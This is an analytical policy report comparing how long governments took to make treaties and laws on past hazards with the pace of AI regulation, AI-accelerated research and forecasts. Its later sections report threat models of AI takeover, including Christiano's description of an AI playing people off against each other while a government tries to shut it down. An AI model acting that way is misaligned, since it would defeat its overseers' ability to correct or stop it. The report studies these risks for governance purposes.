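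Here the method gives the same answer as counting signed treaties out of seven, because every unfinished case has already lasted longer than the slowest finished one. It is more useful for younger cases such as the pandemic agreement, which was not yet open for signature in March 2026, about 4.3 years after governments agreed to negotiate it. If the agreement is added, it counts among the waiting cases at 0.4 and 3.7 years, when the two fastest treaties were signed, and then drops out because the calculation uses nothing after March 2026. The unsigned share after 4.4 years is then 60%, compared with 57% if the agreement is left out and 63% if it is assumed that nobody will ever sign it.

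This is only an illustration, and the seven cases are hand-picked. Removing any one of the three unfinished cases cuts the median from 9.7 years to 4.4. Autonomous weapons would be the easiest to justify removing, because their 13 years run from the start of discussions rather than from a draft treaty. Two more old failures would not be hard to find, and adding them would leave no median, because governments would have signed fewer than half of the proposals (four of nine).

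The starting dates also involve some choice. The biological weapons figure runs from Britain's 1968 working paper, and the ozone figure from 1983, when Nordic countries proposed actual limits on CFCs. Under the stricter dates in the first table, those lags would be 2.8 and about 6 years. The seven-case median would stay at 9.7 years because the NPT is the middle case.

More seriously, the method assumes that an unfinished case has the same prospects as any other case that has waited equally long. That is doubtful for international ownership of atomic energy, which no government is negotiating and which failed long ago by Konken's standard. Reporting two numbers, the chance that a proposal ever succeeds and the time it takes if it does, may be more honest than combining them into one median.

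### The years before a draft

A reasonable starting estimate for a new and demanding treaty is about four to ten years from the first serious proposal to signature. The controls in the Montreal Protocol and the NPT took another two to four years to take effect. A treaty with few parties and light obligations can be much faster. If trade and investment talks are any guide, perhaps a third to a half of serious attempts fail. These figures are rough, and the trade data probably make them look more certain than they are.

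National laws can come much faster, as the 1954 Atomic Energy Act did. One American law isn't enough to establish a base rate, but nothing in the treaty studies suggests that a single government needs ten years to pass a law it wants.

The estimate is much weaker for the period between official recognition and a formal proposal. This period lasted about 6, 7, 13 and 44 years in the four main cases. It was never much shorter than the negotiation or lawmaking that followed, and it was usually much longer. None of the larger studies of negotiations measures it. Doing so would be difficult because researchers can look up the announcements, rounds and signing ceremonies of formal talks, but a hazard that officials discussed for years without proposing anything may leave almost no record. Konken calls the full set of agreements that governments might have proposed "in effect, unknowable".

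## How long rules on AI have taken so far

In February 2024 a California state senator introduced a bill to restrict the most dangerous AI models, only three months after governments first jointly acknowledged the danger. In the four main historical cases, going from official recognition to a formal proposal took six to 44 years. But the California bill failed, and the American laws passed since then require much less of developers.

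### Which alarm to count from

The possible dates for when AI became a recognized hazard span about sixty years. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it let them keep it under control. Good was qualified and published the claim, but nobody was close to building such a machine, so there was nothing to regulate.

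A more specific warning came in June 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described ways a trained system could go wrong, such as finding a trick that earns a high score without doing the task. June 2016 is probably the best date for the warning, although the paper was about accidents in general, not global catastrophe.

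OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch showed millions of people what AI could do, though it was neither a warning nor official recognition of a hazard. In March 2023 a widely known open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, but no leading laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. These executives were warning about their own product, unlike CFC makers, who spent years disputing the case against theirs.

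Official recognition came on 1 November 2023. At a summit at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain had already said in its 2021 AI strategy that it took the long-term risk from advanced AI seriously, but that was one sentence with little action attached, so the Bletchley Declaration is a better date for official recognition.

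| Possible start | Date | Years to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's article | 1965 | About 61 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (warning) | June 2016 | 10.5 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 4.0 |
| Extinction statement | May 2023 | 3.5 |
| Bletchley Declaration (official recognition) | November 2023 | 3.1 |
| AI incidents that alarmed Congress | Summer 2026 | Less than 0.5 |

If the count starts with Good's article, governments have been slower on AI than on almost anything else. If it starts in 2016, they have had 10.5 years, compared with the 15 years between the ozone warning and the first binding limit on CFCs. If it starts at Bletchley, they have had three years. The last row lists the nearest thing to a risk awareness moment in the United States, and little time has passed since then.

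AI also poses several hazards. Lawmakers worried about biased hiring software and faked videos well before most of them had heard of extinction risk, and some of the laws described below deal mainly with those earlier concerns. A short lag for a law on chatbots is therefore little evidence of how soon a law on catastrophic risk will come.

### How worried people are now

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly polled Americans on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said yes rose from 38% in December 2022, the month after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023, then stayed at about half through 2025. The question covers every kind of worry, including jobs and privacy, so it doesn't measure how many people fear a catastrophe.

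In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report a newer poll, more directly about regulation, which found that American voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. Their newsletter, Transformer, commissioned the poll. It is easier to support a slowdown when a pollster brings it up than to base a vote on it, but this is still more public backing than the Montreal Protocol seems to have had.

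In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. The office cites the statement as the reason for a bill that would have a federal agency monitor such research.

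Concern in Congress rose that summer. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about a "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblower accounts. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), called for safety standards set by the government because companies can abandon voluntary ones. These groups had wanted regulation for some time, so the letter is better evidence of what campaigners thought they could now get than of what senators believed.

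The day before, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. By Guest's definition, this could well be a risk awareness moment, since extreme measures had become possible but not likely.

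### China's nine months

China's government was the first to make binding rules for the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published a draft on 11 April 2023, and the final measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The controls were working by the end of August, when Baidu and several other companies had received approval and opened their chatbots to the general public.

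The agency could act quickly because it did not need a vote in the legislature and had experience writing similar rules. It already had rules for recommendation algorithms, and it had issued rules on synthetic images and audio five days before ChatGPT came out. Like the IAEA after Chernobyl, it already had the experts and much of the text it needed.

The measures require a company whose service could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before opening the service to the public. But they exempt research and development that companies don't offer to the public, and they largely govern what a chatbot may tell people, including about politics. A laboratory could train a far more dangerous system without breaking them. China's example shows that a determined government can regulate AI services in under a year, but it is much weaker evidence of how fast such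 a government would limit the development of powerful models.

### Europe's staged and postponed law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk, banning a few and putting safety duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, so work on rules for frontier AI started later than 2021.

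The act entered into force in August 2024, but most of it did not apply yet. The dates below include the changes made by a second law, the AI Omnibus, as described in *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

| Stage | Date | Years since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
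| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on certain uses | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Power to fine those developers | August 2026 | 5.3 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and migration | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | 6.6 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into other products | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 | 7.3 |
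| Compliance by AI in the EU's large shared databases, such as those for visas and asylum | End of 2030 | 9.7 |

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, and the EU signed it into law less than eight months later, on 8 July 2026. Making the rules themselves had taken the EU 38 months. The postponement took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

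The Omnibus loosened parts of the law, but it also added new prohibited practices, according to Cooley, another law firm. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes wider powers for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. Some duties also began on schedule. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, told its members in 2026 that many of them were already subject to the transparency rules, including the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers whose content generators were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the rules for synthetic images, audio, video and text.

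The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter most for catastrophic risk. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers who don't comply and, as a last resort, have a model taken off the European market. These are probably the strictest binding rules on frontier models anywhere, though they don't require anyone to get permission before training one. They became enforceable 2.8 years after the Bletchley summit.

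### California's veto and what followed

California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047, introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. From January 2026, it would also have required a yearly outside audit.

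California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used for something sensitive could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The first objection is reasonable to a point, but a rule for the largest models doesn't prevent other rules for smaller ones, and the law Newsom eventually signed also applies only to the largest.

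That law was SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no safety standard, but a company that breaks its own published plan can be fined up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 is therefore a little stronger than a pure disclosure law because it makes companies' promises binding, though this also gives them a reason to promise less.

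The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban. From 1 January 2027, the amended act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

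Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, two years after those in California's vetoed bill would have started.

| Law | Years from ChatGPT to enactment | Years from ChatGPT to operative control | Main requirement |
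|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | 0.6 | 0.7 | Approval before public release |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 1.5 | 3.7 | Risk reduction and disclosure |
| California SB 53 | 2.8 | 3.1 | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | 3.1 | 4.1 | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | About 3.6 | 4.1, or 5.1 for audits | Disclosure, then audits |

The states enacted the three laws two to three years after the Bletchley summit. California and New York enacted theirs less than a year after the first version of each bill, and California's took effect within about a year of its first version. Legislatures can evidently act quickly on AI when a bill mostly requires companies to publish documents.

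None of the five laws limits how powerful a model a company may train. Both American attempts to stop the release of dangerous models reached a governor's desk within two years of Bletchley, but neither restriction survived. Limits on frontier AI were therefore delayed because governors were unwilling to sign them, not because the rules took long to write.

### Three bills and a promise in Washington

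The United States briefly had a federal rule, made by executive order. An executive order is about the fastest way for a president to make a binding rule, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley Declaration, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

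Congress has not passed a law to replace it. In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft bill, days after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to ArcaMax, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already met heavy opposition. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Obernolte introduced a more focused bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It combined audits and incident reporting with a national standard meant to replace the differing state rules.

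House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By early December there were three main proposals for frontier AI, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

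| Proposal | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan's bill; Obernolte no longer formally backs it | Independent evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill by the Democratic senator Adam Schiff | A licence before each release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

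Only the SAFE AI Act would give the government power to limit development itself. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set limits on how quickly their models improve and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The first permits for large private reactors also took about 18 months, but AI companies, unlike reactor owners, could continue their work in the meantime unless the Secretary stopped them.

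Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to introduce them again. If the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act by the middle of 2027, which would be fast, most of it would apply from the end of 2028, about five years after the Bletchley summit.

In the meantime, the White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed a voluntary safety pact that covers independent audits and protections against systems gaining unauthorized access. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the pact also covers internal controls and oversight by company boards.

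The deadlines came a little later. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. If the companies keep to this schedule, their auditors will be in place about a year before the first audits under Illinois law.

The accord imposes no legal duty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The federal government had also relied on voluntary promises three years earlier, when seven AI companies made safety commitments to Biden in July 2023.

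In practice, AI companies may face somewhat stricter oversight than the law requires. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing in the MONITOR Act as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that companies now treat federal review as a condition of release. But a company that refused review would break no statute, and a president could end the practice without asking Congress.

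### A treaty that one party has ratified

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, is separate from the European Union. In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible, and in 2022 a second committee began drafting. Governments adopted the text on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature on 5 September.

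The treaty took about five years from the first study to signature, and a little over two from the start of drafting. Both are quick for a new treaty. Because the work began well before ChatGPT's release, measuring from that release would give 1.8 years and make governments look faster than they were.

Ratification has been slower. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Only the European Union has ratified, in May 2026. According to Eunews, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so at least three members still have to ratify. The convention then takes effect at the start of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the last of the four remaining ratifications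 came in December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until April 2027.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI won't restrict frontier development when it enters into force. Its parties must protect human rights when AI is used, assess risks and give people a way to complain. The Council of Europe says the convention does not regulate technology as such. It doesn't apply to national defence, and it exempts research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Governments can choose how to apply it to private companies. These exemptions probably helped the drafters finish in two years, much as leaving out inspections helped the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention.

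### Thirteen years to agree to start

In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the parties negotiate a binding treaty on them. The parties decide by consensus, and they did not agree to start drafting anything until 21 November 2026.

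Even then, the 128 parties made only a cautiously worded agreement to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Most countries wanted a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

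| Stage | Date | Years since talks began |
|---|---|---|
| First agreement to discuss the weapons | November 2013 | 0 |
| Formal proposal (Austria, Brazil and Chile) | August 2018 | 4.8 |
| Agreement to draft an instrument | November 2026 | 13.0 |
| Planned end of drafting | Late 2028 | About 15 |
| Binding rule | None by December 2026 | More than 13 |

If the drafters finish on time, a text will come 15 years after the talks began, and it may not be binding. The talks are a poor guide to AI rules in general, because armies value these weapons highly and any one country can block a decision. But they are the closest precedent for a treaty limiting military AI, and a discouraging one. The technology also advanced during the talks, and by 2026 campaigners were pointing out that armies already use AI to help choose targets.

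### Washington and Beijing

The governments of the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development, have only begun to talk about it. The White House summarised the American delegation's message at an AI summit in India in February 2026 as "the rejection of global governance". In early July, the UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, for all 193 members. Brookings, the Washington think tank, titled its review of that summer's meetings *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

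*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, argued in July that the major powers were starting to agree about catastrophic risks, though it described the evidence as scattered. Later events give this view some support. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

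US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. In the terms used for the earlier cases, the two countries have recognized the hazard but have not made a formal proposal. They don't yet have a draft or a negotiating mandate like the one governments gave the chemical weapons negotiators in 1984.

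There is still no treaty limiting frontier AI development, so the lag from official recognition is at least 3.1 years. Earlier treaty efforts were no further along at that point. Three years after American officials recognized the danger to the ozone layer, nobody had started drafting a convention, and three years after the November 1945 declaration on atomic energy, the talks on international control were deadlocked. By that standard an AI treaty isn't late yet, although governments would normally need many more years to complete one.

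## Whether AI forecasts leave enough time

An AI treaty could come as quickly as earlier treaties did and still be too late. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning, which was soon enough to save most of the ozone layer. Some forecasters now think that within three years AI companies could build systems that nobody can control. Governments usually need longer than that to negotiate a demanding treaty.

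### When a rule comes too late

A rule's deadline depends on what the rule does, so there may be time for some AI rules and not others. A ban on building a certain kind of system is of little use once several companies have built one and the method is public, but a requirement to report AI accidents stays useful for as long as anyone can act on the reports.

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach some level of ability, which can be years before or after the deadline for a rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six things that people may be timing, including the arrival of a particular ability, its effects on the physical world, and the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change how things turn out. A treaty meant to stop people from losing control of AI has to work before that point.

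The deadline for binding rules could come before the most capable systems exist, partly because AI companies' research could be stolen. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks the companies protect that research badly. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If that work spread, a treaty covering a handful of companies would no longer cover everyone who could build a dangerous system.

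Capable AI could also make a rule harder to enforce. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano describes a government trying to shut AI down while the AI plays people off against each other. The public might not know whether to blame the AI, the companies or the government.

The deadline for rules could also fall after very capable systems are built, since a company might keep such a system under control for years. Governments could use that time to limit who may copy it and what it may do, and to decide whether anyone may build a stronger one. The Montreal Protocol's limits took effect after the ozone hole had formed and still prevented much worse damage. But the ozone layer recovers once people stop releasing CFCs, and there is no comparable reason to expect people to regain control of AI systems after losing it.

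### AI that speeds up AI research

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

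METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the doubling. The likely cause matters more than the doubling itself, because the pace could keep rising if better AI helps researchers build better AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year.

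The evidence has weaknesses. The doubling comes from an index of benchmark scores on tasks with clear answers. Different ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR also reports that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

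Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of the company's research that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of that work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, puts "leads" in quotation marks. That caution seems reasonable because Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

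Anthropic also has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe but says they may already have crossed the threshold.

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic's researchers must be working roughly ten times as fast to produce it:

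1. AI progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double the total. Cotra uses two to three times.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
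3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is consistent with the factor of ten that Cotra calls very uncertain. If this acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year. The second step seems the weakest. If progress depends more on experiments than on labour, researchers would need an even larger speed-up to explain the same doubling, but speeding them up further would also help less.

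### Forecasts from one year to several decades

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to METR within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

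The forecasters got most of their dates by extending trends. The recent trend in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity give mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the group's main simulation after they discarded every run that didn't match METR's findings. That date deserves the least weight because the remaining runs are ones the group had considered very unlikely. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the simulation gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The forecasters haven't settled why their model was wrong.

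Their forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November the whole group expected one in 2027.

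The group has also overestimated the pace of AI progress, in its best-known work, a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

Christiano's forecast is closer to a deadline because it concerns takeover. He opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions that matter on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would be about as effective as one ordinary person trying to stop the American military.

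Days later, in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of AI takeover at about 10% over the next year. He gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports his three-year estimate of near 50%, which assumes that AI companies take no proactive steps. Christiano was speaking for himself, not for the OpenAI Foundation's board. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until their security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months, and he admits that few people share this view.

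Mowshowitz thinks these updates go in the right direction but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

Most of these forecasts rely on METR's report, so they aren't independent. Christiano also cites the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month.

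Other people expect AI to change the world slowly, as electricity and computers did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in 2025, calling AI a "normal technology". Companies have to find uses for a new tool and reorganize around it, which can take decades even when the tool improves quickly. Similarly, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled.

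In spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress a lot. METR's report is fairly direct evidence that this had changed by autumn, at least at one company.

If AI spread slowly through the economy, governments would have more time to deal with lost jobs or with hospitals and banks that depend on AI. Slow spread would do less to delay a danger that starts inside an AI company, because these companies already use their own systems heavily. The disagreement is partly about whether AI could take over without first spreading through the economy. Christiano thinks it could, and describes how even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become too capable for people to control. If Christiano is wrong, the deadline for a treaty against takeover may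 be decades away.

| Forecast | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, but surprising if nothing close exists by the end of 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
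| Christiano | AI takeover | About 10% within a year, near 50% within three |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Large effects across the economy | Decades |

All of these except the last assume, at least in part, that nobody slows AI development on purpose.

### Guest's estimate of four years

In 2023 Guest, who proposed the idea of a risk awareness moment, also estimated how long a safety agreement between the United States and China would take. The agreement would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with goals its makers did not intend. Chips would log their activity, inspectors would visit data centres, and members would stop selling AI chips to countries that stayed out.

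Guest started from five reference classes and gave each a weight. The last column below multiplies the weight by the mean.

| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 |
| Safeguards agreements between the IAEA and richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 |
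| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 |
| Those multilateral agreements that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | 4.54 |

The last two classes both come from Simonelli's data, and the last is a subset of the other, so half the weight goes to overlapping evidence. Guest says this kind of overlap makes the combined range look too narrow.

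The safeguards class contributes about 40% of the average with only 20% of the weight. Unlike the other classes, it measures the time from when a country joined the NPT to when its inspection agreement took effect, and a country with little nuclear industry had little reason to hurry. Without this class, and with the other weights scaled up, the average falls to 3.3 years. But it is the only one of the five that runs past signature to the date inspections became binding, so leaving it out improves the estimate of how long governments take to sign an agreement and worsens the estimate of how long they take to start checking compliance.

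Guest then lowered the average from 4.5 years to four, mainly because leaders who feared a catastrophe would negotiate faster than usual. Guest kept the adjustment small because those leaders might also stall while waiting to learn which safety measures work. Guest gave a 90% chance that the true figure is between two and eight years.

The four years run from the risk awareness moments in both countries, while most of the historical figures run from the start of talks or the first written proposal. Guest's assumption that frightened governments would start talks within months is probably the most doubtful part of the estimate. In the four main historical cases, getting from official recognition to a formal proposal took about six years or more, although some governments had recognized the hazard without being very alarmed by it.

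Guest also estimated the chance that the United States and China would begin serious negotiations at all, assuming risk awareness moments among officials and the public in both countries and a hard push by advocates. Guest gave a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what kind of deal they wanted, and then a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. The combined chance is 42%, which Guest rounded to 40%. The 60% and 70% figures are judgments, because Guest found no good data on how often countries conclude the agreements they propose.

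Guest did not estimate the deadline, which left open whether four years would be soon enough.

### An answer from Bristol, three years later

In a follow-up soon afterwards, a researcher at the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance of having enough time at "at least" 40%. The researcher used Guest's estimate of four years for the negotiations, although their own first guess was one or two. They added six to twelve months to get oversight working, or as little as one to three months with good preparation.

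The deadline depended on "transformative AI", defined as AI that could raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to over 20%. The follow-up considered three ways for the agreement to become useless:

- AI might become so efficient that controlling chips no longer limited it. The researcher gave this a 20–40% chance, around the time transformative AI arrived.
- AI might take over politically. The researcher thought this more than 80% likely within a year of transformative AI.
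- The economy might come to depend on AI so heavily that regulating it became too costly. The researcher gave this a 60–80% chance and expected it about two years before transformative AI.

So the deadline could come two years before the technology. That seemed less alarming in 2023, because the literature review behind the estimate gave a median date of 2045 for transformative AI, which would put the deadline in 2043, about 20 years away. The 40% was an overall judgment, not calculated by multiplying these figures.

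The newer forecasts undermine this answer. The researcher doubted that transformative AI was close, but the AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That isn't quite the same milestone, but if the two are similar enough and such AI does arrive by then, a deadline two years earlier has already passed. But dependence on AI is a questionable deadline. Governments regulate banks and electricity companies even though people depend on them, and they could restrict new AI systems while letting people keep using old ones.

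The follow-up was more accurate about politics. It gave a 60% chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026, and Congress had something close to one that summer. But the United States and China have not started negotiating limits on AI development.

### The odds of signing in time

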